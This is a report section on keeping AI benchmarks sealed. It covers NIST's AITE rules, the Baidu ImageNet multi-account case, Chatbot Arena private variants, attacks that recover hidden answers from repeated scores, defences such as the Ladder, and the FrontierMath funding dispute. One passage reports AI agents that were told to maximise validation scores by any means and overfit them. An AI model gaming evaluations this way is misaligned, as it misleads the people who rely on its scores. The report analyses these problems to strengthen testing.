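False alarms are weighted so heavily that a single one can make a score much worse. The test has 3,000 sets of frames, so one false alarm means a rate of at least 1 in 3,000 and adds at least 0.66 to the score. If NIST applied its formula as printed, the example model's score of 0.0688 means it raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the events.

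This is a good result, but the interval of 0.0309 to 0.104 greatly understates its uncertainty. By the rule of three, a model that raises no false alarms in 3,000 trials could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. That rate would add 1.98 to the score and make the model far worse than one that always answers "no". Bootstrapping cannot detect this risk because it only resamples the observed results, which contain no false alarms. NIST would need more than 6,000 sets without an event to show with 95% confidence that such a model beats one that always answers "no".

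The score may instead be the cost before NIST divided it, in which case a model that always answered "no" would score 0.01 and the example model would do nearly seven times worse. The weights are also odd, since they penalize showing a dispatcher harmless images 20 times as heavily as missing an emergency. If someone swapped the two costs by mistake, the multiplier should be 4.95, not 1,980. Such an error is possible, because the specification contains wording about matching a "target individual" that was apparently left over from a different kind of test. An outside researcher with the individual answers and labels could settle the matter in minutes.

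### What CUI status requires

In its FAQ, NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is unclassified information that the government holds, or that someone holds on its behalf, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. An executive order created the category in 2010. Before that, agencies used their own labels and handling rules, which were often inconsistent.

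The detailed rule is in eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), part of the online edition of US federal regulations. The minimum requirements for an agency such as NIST include the following:

- Its computer systems must protect the information at the "moderate" level or above, the middle of three federal levels.
- Staff must keep the information under their direct control or behind at least one physical barrier.
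- People may have access only for a lawful government purpose.
- Staff must receive training when they start work and at least every two years afterwards.
- When the agency destroys the information, nobody must be able to recover it.

An agency may share controlled unclassified information (CUI) with a company, and should sign an agreement first whenever feasible. The agreement must require the company to follow the CUI rules and report any failure to do so, and must state that misuse carries penalties under applicable law. The company's own computers must normally meet a separate standard, which NIST wrote for organisations outside the federal government after concerns that they would struggle to apply the controls for federal systems.

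An agency can designate information as CUI only if it fits a category in the public registry kept by the National Archives, which oversees the programme. Labelling anything else as CUI counts as misuse. NIST has not said which category covers AITE submissions. A company's secret weights would probably qualify as proprietary business information, but an open-weight model seems less likely to qualify, since anyone can download it.

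The status also gives a data provider less legal protection than the provider may expect. The rule creates no right that a private party can enforce against the government, so if NIST leaked a hospital's records, the hospital could not sue under the rule and would need to rely on the Participation Agreement or another law. The status does not settle whether NIST must release a dataset under the Freedom of Information Act, which NIST would have to decide by the act's own criteria.

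#### Present protection and future security

In the FAQ, NIST promises CUI protection for whatever participants submit, but in the road map it lists sufficient security for CUI data among its intentions for the finished programme. If the system can already protect submissions to the CUI standard, it is unclear why this is still a goal.

NIST may have two kinds of data in mind. The road map refers to "controlled (operational) but unclassified information", which suggests records from government agencies' working systems. The law sets special handling requirements for some categories of controlled unclassified information (CUI), in addition to the basic ones. NIST could be applying the basic requirements now and preparing for the special ones later.

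Alternatively, the system may not yet meet the standard, and the FAQ may describe how AITE will eventually work. The public documents do not rule this out. A leak of the scripted videos or charge stability diagrams in the first three datasets would spoil a test but harm nobody. The shortfall would matter a great deal for patient records, so a provider should ask NIST before sending any whether the system is approved to hold CUI today, and for which categories.

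### What the public documents leave open

NIST's public documents only partly cover who checks access to the data, and they don't cover the other questions that affect how well a test stays sealed. The Participation Agreement may cover some of those.

#### Whether test items leave NIST

NIST does not say what happens if a developer offers a model only through its own API. Under the FAQ, any model that "can adhere to the API" can take part, but "API" here seems to mean the format in which NIST's software exchanges questions and answers with a model. A model could follow that format whether it runs on NIST's computers or the developer's.

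Some of the wording suggests, but does not establish, that models run at NIST. Providers "submit" them, NIST promises to protect them, and it calls the environment sequestered. However, ARIA's providers also submitted applications, and these stayed on the developers' servers. NIST was clearer about an earlier test of software that recognises activities in video, writing that it would run the submitted programs on sequestered data with its own hardware.

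The CUI rule would not prevent NIST from using a developer's API. NIST could send the developer test items with CUI status if the developer had a lawful government purpose for receiving them, and the items would keep that status. The developer could hardly claim that training its next model on the items served such a purpose, but NIST would have to rely on the developer to obey the rule, as it did with the prompts in ARIA.

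If NIST insists on receiving the weights instead, data providers will probably not get the measurements of "top models" that the FAQ offers them. CAISI's work with OpenMined might eventually solve this problem, but the AITE documents do not mention that work.

#### How often a developer may resubmit a model

The public documents set no limit on resubmissions and no wait like the four-month one in NIST's face recognition tests. For now, the queue will slow down any developer who wants to tune a model to the hidden data. But NIST wants to automate the whole process, and the queue will then offer less protection unless NIST adds a limit.

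#### Whether one firm may supply both data and models

No published rule forbids an organisation from joining both tracks. NIST invites organisations to take part "in one of the ways described above", which could mean that each must choose a single track but reads more like a general invitation.

A firm in both tracks could submit a model to a test whose questions and answers it already has. Another team at the firm might also train on the dataset by accident. NIST can guard its own copy, but the provider keeps the original, so the claim that no model has trained on the data also depends on how carefully the provider controls it. A sensible rule would bar a provider's models, and those of its partners, from being ranked on its own dataset. At the least, NIST could name the data provider beside each score. The specifications for the first three tests do not name an outside provider.

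#### Who checks access to the data

If the datasets are CUI, NIST must review its CUI handling at least once a year, and the National Archives oversees how agencies comply. Both checks cover the agency's CUI programme as a whole. No AITE document provides for an audit of who opened a particular dataset or for giving the data provider a copy of the access log.

#### When a dataset retires

Each dataset has a version number, and NIST plans to add harder tasks as models improve. It has not said when it will withdraw an old dataset, or whether it will then publish, return or destroy the data.

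The Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) rule gives only general guidance on when to lift controls. Agencies should lift them as soon as practicable once information no longer needs them and, where feasible, mark the information with a date or event for lifting them. Lifting the controls does not authorise publication. NIST would have to keep protecting a dataset that had leaked onto the web, even though it was now useless as a secret test, because a leak does not lift the controls.

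#### Whether outside researchers can inspect the data

The public documents describe no way for outside researchers to inspect a dataset. Researchers can read the specifications and scores and submit their own models, but they cannot check the labels, look for badly framed questions or see which items a model got wrong. NIST itself found the wrong identity labels in its mugshots, after publishing results from them for about two years. Many AITE datasets will come from outside fields, and NIST staff may be less able to notice such errors in them.

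CUI status does not rule out independent review. Under the CUI rule, agencies should permit access when it serves a lawful government purpose and no other restriction applies, and checking a government test for errors could well qualify. NIST could admit a few independent reviewers under a written agreement, or publish a small sample of questions from each test with the correct answers. So far it has published neither a procedure for reviewers nor sample questions.

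## ImageNet and Chatbot Arena: how repeated scoring gives a hidden test away

NIST's four-month wait between face recognition submissions limits how much developers can learn from their scores. On two of the best-known AI leaderboards, ImageNet and Chatbot Arena, some developers got far more attempts than their competitors.

### The ImageNet case

In the ImageNet challenge, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Participants could download the test photographs, but the organisers withheld the correct labels and ran a server that scored each set of predictions. They allowed two submissions a week.

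On 19 May 2015 the organisers announced that one group had got round this limit by creating several accounts. In a second notice on 2 June, they identified the group as a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu (ImageNet, 2015). The team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. It made more than 40 of its submissions in five days in March.

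The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked it to stay out of the challenge and off the server for 12 months. The request covered every ImageNet task, because the tasks share data and the team's later work might build on what it had learned. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for a "mistake". Baidu dismissed him after an inquiry, and he told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules.

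Baidu had claimed a record error rate of 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft, according to The Register (2015). Luck could explain part of Baidu's lead of 0.22 percentage points over Google. The test had 100,000 photographs, so if all 200 submissions had been equally good and had made unrelated mistakes, the best would have looked about 0.18 points better than it really was. The effect of luck was probably smaller, since similar programs make mostly the same mistakes. But ImageNet's organizers also pointed out that the team could use the scores to decide which methods to develop next, and it is hard to estimate how much this helped.

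### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π_i and assumes model i beats model j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). Developers can test unreleased models there under false names and see their scores privately.

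*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tracked these tests from January to March 2025. It counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the Llama 4 release, and 16 more on the site's image leaderboard. Google had 10. The paper's conference version adds that the developer with 27 variants then published one model, which took second place.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they used its models to measure the benefit of extra attempts. They submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between its two entries. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. In a simulation, a developer that tested 20 variants and kept the best gained about 50 points. (The paper's own summary of findings gives about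 100 points for 10 variants, which does not match.)

Access to the site's prompts helped too. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data taken from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, the copies beat a rival model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly.

#### The operators' reply

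LMArena, which runs the site and now calls itself Arena, disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It replied that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and objected that an AI model, not human voters, judges the answers on ArenaHard. It also noted that the margins of error for the two identical entries overlap. They do overlap, but a developer who sees both scores and publishes the higher one still gains rank from the noise.

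Chatbot Arena's operators estimate that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. In their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they object that the original simulation showed a 100-point gain only because the researchers had chosen how widely the scores varied. The current version simulates individual votes, and the gain for 20 variants is half as large.

The remaining gap arises partly because the operators counted only luck among identical models, while Singh and colleagues also included real differences between variants. Helping a developer find its best model is arguably part of the site's purpose. The 11-point figure also depends on the number of votes, because random error shrinks with the square root of that number. With 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the gain would be about 19 points.

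Chatbot Arena can correct for luck by collecting new votes after a model's release. Under its April 2026 policy, a privately tested model's score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The host of a sealed test with fixed questions can't correct for luck by running the model again, because a model that was lucky on those questions will be just as lucky the second time.

New votes do not help if a developer has tailored a model to the voters. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised for human preference, and Arena said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every private score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena still shares private results only with the developer and allows several variants, so the public cannot see how many attempts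 went into a score.

### Why scores give away answers

Suppose a test has n yes/no questions, and the answer to half of them is yes. A participant who knows nothing submits k answer sheets filled in at random, and the host returns the exact accuracy of each. The participant then reverses every answer on each sheet that scored below half and, for each question, chooses the most common answer across the revised sheets.

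On a random sheet, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones averages zero and has a standard deviation of √n. Reversing the bad sheets makes this difference positive on all of them, with an average of √(2n/π). For n = 3,000 that is about 44, so a typical sheet has 1,522 right answers and 1,478 wrong ones. Each sheet now has about a 50.7% chance of being right on any given question.

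This small advantage adds up over many sheets. Count a right answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1. On a given question, each sheet contributes √(2/(πn)) on average, so k sheets contribute k√(2/(πn)), while the random variation in their total is only about √k. The majority is right if the total is positive. Dividing the average by the variation gives the probability of this:

Expected accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

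Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. With n = 3,000 and k = 300, the result is Φ(0.252), or about 60%. The participant has learned nothing about the subject and would score 50% on new questions. Keeping only the best of the 300 random sheets would give about 52.6%, so most of the gain comes from combining the sheets.

When k is much smaller than n, the formula is close to 1/2 + (1/π)√(k/n), so the participant needs four times as many submissions to double the gain.

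In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) ran a similar attack that discarded the bad sheets instead of reversing them. They simulated a competition with 12,000 hidden answers, 4,000 of which counted towards the public leaderboard. The attacker's public score kept improving, but accuracy on the other 8,000 answers stayed at chance.

The attack works even without access to the questions. A developer could submit a series of programs, each using a different arbitrary calculation on the pixels to turn every test image into a yes or no. The final program would do all 300 calculations and take the vote. Keeping the data on the host's computers, as NIST does, therefore does not stop the attack.

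More detailed scores can reveal answers much faster. Some competitions ask for probabilities and score them by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes. A participant can choose a different probability for each item so that each possible set of answers would produce a different score, then work out the answers from the score. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) describes using this method to get a perfect score and fourth place out of 848 in the first stage of a cervical cancer screening contest on Kaggle, a competition website, which had meant that stage mainly as practice.

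### Defences

#### Submission limits

A limit on submissions keeps k small. On a balanced test with 3,000 questions, ImageNet's limit of two submissions a week would allow 104 a year, enough for the attack above to gain about six points. NIST's face recognition rule allows three a year, enough to gain about one point. The AITE documents set no limit.

A submission limit only works if the host knows who is submitting. Baidu's team used extra accounts to get around ImageNet's limit, and the organisers did not notice for almost six months.

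#### Rounded scores

Rounding scores hides small changes, but it must be very coarse to stop the attack. Blum and Hardt proved that the attack still works when the host rounds to the nearest 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for a test of 4,000 items. Kaggle rounded much more finely, to 0.001 points. For ImageNet's 100,000 photographs, 1/√n is 0.32 points. Rounding to that level doesn't guarantee any protection against the attack, but it could have hidden the difference between Baidu's and Google's scores.

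#### Separate public and final sets

Kaggle scores submissions on one part of the test data during a competition and uses the rest for the final ranking. Participants get no feedback from the final part, so ordinary statistics apply to it. If k entries are fixed before the host scores them on n items, the chance that any score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). For a single entry and 8,400 items, the size of the final set in one Kaggle contest, the measured score is within 1.5 percentage points of the true score with 95% confidence.

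This does not protect the public leaderboard. The final set also loses its guarantee once developers see the results and submit again, so a permanent testbed would need a new final set for each round. NIST's holdout set in TrojAI was a variation on this idea.

#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to keep a public leaderboard accurate however many entries a participant submits. It works as follows:

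1. The host scores the new entry and compares it with the participant's best score so far.
2. If the entry is better by more than a set margin, the host releases its score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, the host repeats the old best score.

The participant learns something new only by setting a record, which can happen only a limited number of times. If each record must beat the last by at least one percentage point, a participant who starts at 50% accuracy can set at most 50 more.

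Blum and Hardt proved that, for k submissions and n test items, the leaderboard's error is with high probability at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On a test with 3,000 items, increasing the number of submissions from 300 to 3,000 raises the simple attack's gain from 10 points to 29, but raises this bound by only about 5%. They also proved that no method can achieve a worst-case error below the order of √(log(k)/n). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) presents a randomised version that comes closer to that limit. To halve the guaranteed error, a host needs about eight times as many items with the original Ladder and under six times as many with the randomised one.

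The guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 300 submissions and 3,000 items, the theorem guarantees only that the leaderboard is within about 23 points of the true score. The Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's experiments, where an attack adapted to it gained very little. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, and the rankings barely changed.

Telling participants less gives a more useful guarantee. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tell participants only whether an entry beat the previous best. With 5,000 test items and at most 50 entries, of which at most seven set a new best, the measured accuracy of every entry that sets a new best is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy, with 95% confidence. In their tests, AI agents that design and train other models did at least as well with this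 limited feedback as agents that saw full scores.

The Ladder also has trouble with multiple accounts if the host runs it separately for each one. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Against 30 accounts, as in the Baidu case, a host would need about 30 times as many items. Blum and Hardt suggest running the Ladder for each leaderboard rank instead, which avoids the problem.

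#### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a different approach, in which the host mostly confirms what a developer already knows. The developer has a training set, and the host keeps a holdout set from the same source.

1. The host measures the model's accuracy on both sets.
2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, such as one point plus some random noise, the host returns the training result.
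3. If they differ by more, the host returns the holdout result with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the host stops answering.

The noise limits how much the answers can depend on any single test item, a property called differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues proved that the host can accurately answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with n, provided the budget grows more slowly than n².

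This guarantee is also impractical at the scale of most AI tests. Under the published theorem, a host would need about 62 million holdout items to answer 300 queries to within five points, with 95% confidence and a budget of 10. Using new items for each query would take about 1,900 per query, or roughly 560,000 in total. Dwork and colleagues note that tighter calculations are possible, so the real requirement may be much lower than 62 million.

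The method also assumes that developers have data from the same source, but NIST gives face recognition developers none. The proof allows other estimates in place of the training result, so a developer could predict its own score and ask the host to confirm it.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

Overfitting to a test means improving on its particular items without improving on the task. Despite the theory, researchers have often found little of it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14% on the new ImageNet set, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order, and each point gained on the old set corresponded to more than a point gained on the new one. If years of repeated testing had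 caused overfitting, the newest models should have lost the most. Accuracy more likely fell because the new photographs were somewhat harder.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But Kaggle contestants know they will be ranked on a separate final set, so they gain nothing by fitting the public one, while developers on a permanent leaderboard don't have that reason to avoid it.

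Blum and Hardt offer one explanation for these results. Researchers who check only whether a new model clearly beats their last one are in effect applying the Ladder to their own scores.

Newer work mostly supports the reassuring view for ordinary research. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, 2026) trained 36,000 models and chose their settings, such as the learning rate, either on the test set or on separate validation data. With 30 candidates per choice, both methods picked the same model in nearly half the runs on CIFAR-10. Choosing on the test set inflated scores, but usually by less than the normal variation between runs. Rankings barely changed when every model got the same treatment. Fregonara and colleagues agree that developers who tune on the test set gain an unfair advantage when others don't, as in the Baidu case.

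The evidence is less reassuring for automated search. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle contests for AI agents. In those experiments, choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) examines GEPA, a tool that automatically improves an agent's instructions. GEPA produced strong gains on a fixed set of tasks, but they carried over weakly or not at all to new tasks.

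An agent's instructions also matter. When Bertran and colleagues told agents to maximise their validation scores by any means, and let them read the validation data, the scores were more than 10% better than results on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A sealed test would keep that data from agents, but they could still learn from the scores. The ImageNet and Kaggle studies examined entries that people had to prepare themselves. An agent can produce hundreds of variants with little human effort, so hosts can no longer rely on the work of preparing entries to limit submissions.

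## FrontierMath: when a funder can see the test

A limit on submissions restrains only developers who need the host to score their models. OpenAI had its own copy of most of FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, and could test its models on it as often as it liked. The public and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this more than two months after the benchmark's launch in November 2024.

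Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, built FrontierMath. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can reason and run Python code, then submits a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, regardless of the reasoning.

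### The contract

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025) states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.

- OpenAI receives the problems and solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch keeps back.
- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch may not share the problems or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
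- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly.

Epoch therefore held the test but did not own it. It could run the test and report bad results for OpenAI, but it could not deny OpenAI access or grant access to anyone else. An independent auditor who wanted to check the problems would need permission from OpenAI, whose models the test ranks. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation could face a similar conflict if a data provider also develops models.

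Epoch says it approached several possible funders before it partnered with OpenAI. A commenter on LessWrong used Epoch's job adverts to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. If that is right, a public agency or a foundation could have paid for it without involving AI developers.

### What Epoch told the mathematicians

Before it announced FrontierMath, Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to disclose their partnership. It received permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024. That day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but did not mention there that OpenAI owned the problems or had the answers.

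The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the arrangement in January. Contributors had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them to keep the questions confidential by not discussing them over email or writing them in common online editors. Meanwhile, OpenAI was receiving most of the questions with their solutions. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reported that six contributors had not known about OpenAI's exclusive access.

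Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote in reply to the post that the institute had made a mistake. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing either the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data. A few days later, Epoch said in a clarification that the contract had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both statements can be true if Epoch could mention a sponsor but not name it. Epoch told some mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but not systematically.

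Contributors probably cared more about the sponsor's access than its name. Some commenters thought mathematicians had joined to build a warning system for dangerous capabilities, and would not have wanted to give a developer a target to improve against. Others doubted that a few hundred problems would speed up a company that already had plenty of hard ones, or thought informing the public about AI's progress was worth some acceleration. Contributors could have weighed these arguments for themselves if Epoch had told them who would receive their work.

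### The promise not to train

Besiroglu also disclosed a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the problems and solutions "in model training". Commenters urged Epoch to get this in writing. One contributor replied that a written promise would not reassure them much, since outsiders could not check it and people often train on data without noticing. Another commenter said a written promise would at least increase OpenAI's legal risk if a whistleblower exposed a breach.

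The agreement, as Besiroglu described it, also did not prohibit OpenAI from scoring many versions of a model on the problems and keeping the best. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong post, describes this as the more realistic worry, because hard problems are more useful to a developer for measuring models than as text to memorise. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. His statement goes further than the verbal agreement, but outsiders cannot check it either.

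### OpenAI's score and Epoch's

OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when most rival models scored about 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the result but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen.

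On 18 April 2025 Epoch published its own score for o3, about 10%, which was 15 points below OpenAI's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* gives two possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of the model, and the set of problems had changed since December. With a few hundred problems, the gap is too large to be luck. But without scores for both versions of o3 on both sets of problems, outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed, or whether OpenAI's access played any part.

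Epoch published a score for o3 that was less than half as high as OpenAI's, although the economist Paul Romer had predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of the model. The right to publish was one of the better terms in Epoch's contract.

OpenAI has continued to report its own results on the benchmark. When it released GPT-5.2, for example, it announced a score of 40.3% on Tiers 1 to 3.

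### A part that no developer has seen

Romer's other objection was harder to answer. OpenAI would receive the statements of the 50 held-out problems, and Romer pointed out in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the company could pay mathematicians to solve them. A developer that has the questions can also practise on similar ones.

Epoch went further with Tier 4, the later and harder expansion, and withheld both the statements and the solutions of 20 problems. The table shows how Epoch divided the problems before it revised the benchmark in June 2026, along with the scores of two OpenAI models. The figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

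| Part of the test | Problems | What OpenAI held | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, shared | 237 | Problems and solutions | – | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | Problems only | – | 42% |
| Tier 4, shared | 28 | Problems and solutions | 18% | 25% |
| Tier 4, held out | 20 | Nothing | 50% | 55% |

On Tier 4, OpenAI's models did much worse on the problems OpenAI held than on the rest. If OpenAI had fitted the models to the problems it held, they should have done better on them. Epoch concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro's results gave no evidence of overfitting, and that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences between the two sets of problems was statistically significant.

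That is fair, but the comparison is weak because it assumes that the shared and held-out problems are equally hard, and on Tier 4 they probably aren't. If they were, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Easier held-out problems could hide a real advantage on the shared ones. Epoch could check this by publishing separate scores on the shared and held-out problems for models from other companies, which have had access to neither set. If those models also did better on the held-out problems, difficulty would explain the gap.

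On Tiers 1 to 3, the held-out set is too small to support a firm conclusion. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the shared problems than on the held-out ones, but the 95% interval runs from roughly −4 to 25 points, which is compatible with anything from no advantage to a very large one.

Testing also exposes the held-out problems. Epoch's software had trouble with timeouts when it ran GPT-5.2 Pro through the API, so staff entered the Tier 4 problems by hand on the ChatGPT website. This sent the statements of all 20 held-out problems, but not their solutions, through OpenAI's computers. Preventing such exposure requires a technical method of hiding prompts from the developer, which was the aim of a double-blind pilot with Google's Gemini in 2026.

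Keeping the problems secret did not protect them against relevant research that was already public. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

### How access and disclosure changed

After the dispute, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information about each benchmark. Its FrontierMath pages now state that OpenAI paid for the work and still has exclusive access to part of it, and they link to a conflict of interest statement.

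Epoch AI chose different terms for a newer benchmark of unsolved problems. According to its *FrontierMath* page on these "Open Problems", Epoch charges a fee for access to the verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions, and promises to grant access uniformly and never exclusively to one organisation. A developer with a verifier can make as many attempts as it can afford, but this does little harm because an answer that passes a sound verifier is a real solution, regardless of how many attempts failed first. By the end of July 2026, AI had solved three of the 50 problems, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

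*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) also does away with the hidden answer key. It uses 68 public conjectures that were still open in August 2026, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none. Because the conjectures were open, there were no known answers to leak, and anyone can read the questions. Burnham (2026), in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, warns that the formal statements may contain errors, but outsiders can check for these.

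This approach has drawbacks. When four of five models score zero, the test cannot rank those four, and once someone publishes a proof, later models can train on it. The approach also suits mathematics far better than medicine or policing, where software cannot check an answer that no expert knows.

### Errors in the hidden problems

On 11 May 2026 Epoch announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and that it believed most of the flags were right. After a human review, Epoch released version 2 on 12 June, with 123 problems corrected and 5 removed in Tiers 1 to 3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, with similar rates in Tiers 1 to 3 (43%) and Tier 4 (38%).

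Errors on this scale make the older scores hard to interpret. If a third of the problems were faulty and no model could earn a point on them, a perfect model would have scored 67%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 would correspond to 75% on the sound problems. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Epoch estimated in October 2025 that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of models at the time. Some of the remaining problems may have been out of reach only because their stored answers were wrong.

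Scores on the corrected test are much higher. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% of Tier 4 in June, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved about 75% of Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Part of the rise since GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on Tier 4 comes from better models, and part may come from the corrected problems. Fable 5's lead shows that a developer could beat OpenAI without having the problems, but OpenAI's own scores might still have been lower without them.

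Public tests have serious errors too. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. OpenAI's "broken" and Epoch's "errors" may not mean the same thing, so these rates do not show that hidden tests are worse. But any competent team could have audited SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, while only Epoch and OpenAI could compare most FrontierMath questions with their solutions, and Epoch's full review came about 18 months after the launch.

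Exclusive access can also make errors in a benchmark unfair to developers who lack that access. When the grading software rejects a model's correct answer, a developer with the solutions can notice and object, while its competitors see only a lower score. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems and raised the scores of five OpenAI entries, counting different settings of a model separately. Each problem was worth about two percentage points. Epoch reported finding these faults itself, and nothing suggests that OpenAI asked for the changes, but a rival without the solutions could not have asked for them.

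### Can reviewers and samples replace release?

A host can let outsiders check a test without publishing all of it. It can release sample questions, admit reviewers under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the errors they find. Epoch has done some of this. It has released 12 problems, shown models' solutions to the mathematicians who wrote the problems, and published the number of corrections in each part of the test.

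Even a small sample can expose a very bad test. If 42% of problems contain errors, a random sample of 12 will include at least one faulty problem more than 99% of the time. The sample has to be random because a host that picks its own examples is likely to pick clear ones. Small samples can also miss moderate error rates. If 5% of problems contain errors, all 12 would be sound more than half the time. To measure an error rate of around 30% to within 5 points, reviewers would need to check about 170 of FrontierMath's original 350 problems. Publishing that many would make about half the test unusable, so the reviewers would need to keep the problems private.

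Confidential review alone is not enough. Expert mathematicians had vetted FrontierMath's problems before the errors were found. A second group of reviewers, chosen by someone other than the host or the funder, would have more reason to look for mistakes and less reason to downplay them. AI makes such a review cheaper, but the reviewers should run an open-weight model on the host's own computers so that the questions and answers do not reach another developer.

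With these safeguards, reviewers could answer most questions about the quality of the problems without full release. They could not establish what OpenAI did with its copy, which would require access to the company's training data and internal test records, or a large enough set of comparable problems that the company had never held.

The case for secrecy also weakens as models approach a perfect score. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, and Claude Fable 5 had solved all but about five of them by June. Epoch could eventually retire the test and publish every problem so that anyone could check the old results, but it would first need OpenAI's written permission to publish the problems OpenAI commissioned.

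## Double-blind testing: the Gemini pilot of 2026

Epoch had to type its 20 held-out problems into OpenAI's website to test GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath's hardest tier. In August 2026 Google announced a pilot meant to avoid this kind of exposure. Outside testers put private questions to one of Google's Gemini models inside a secure enclave, which was supposed to hide the questions from Google and the model's weights from the testers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first such test of a proprietary frontier model. "Double-blind" here means that two organisations run a test together without seeing each other's confidential data, whereas in a drug trial it means that neither patients nor doctors know who gets the drug.

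### The two-sided problem

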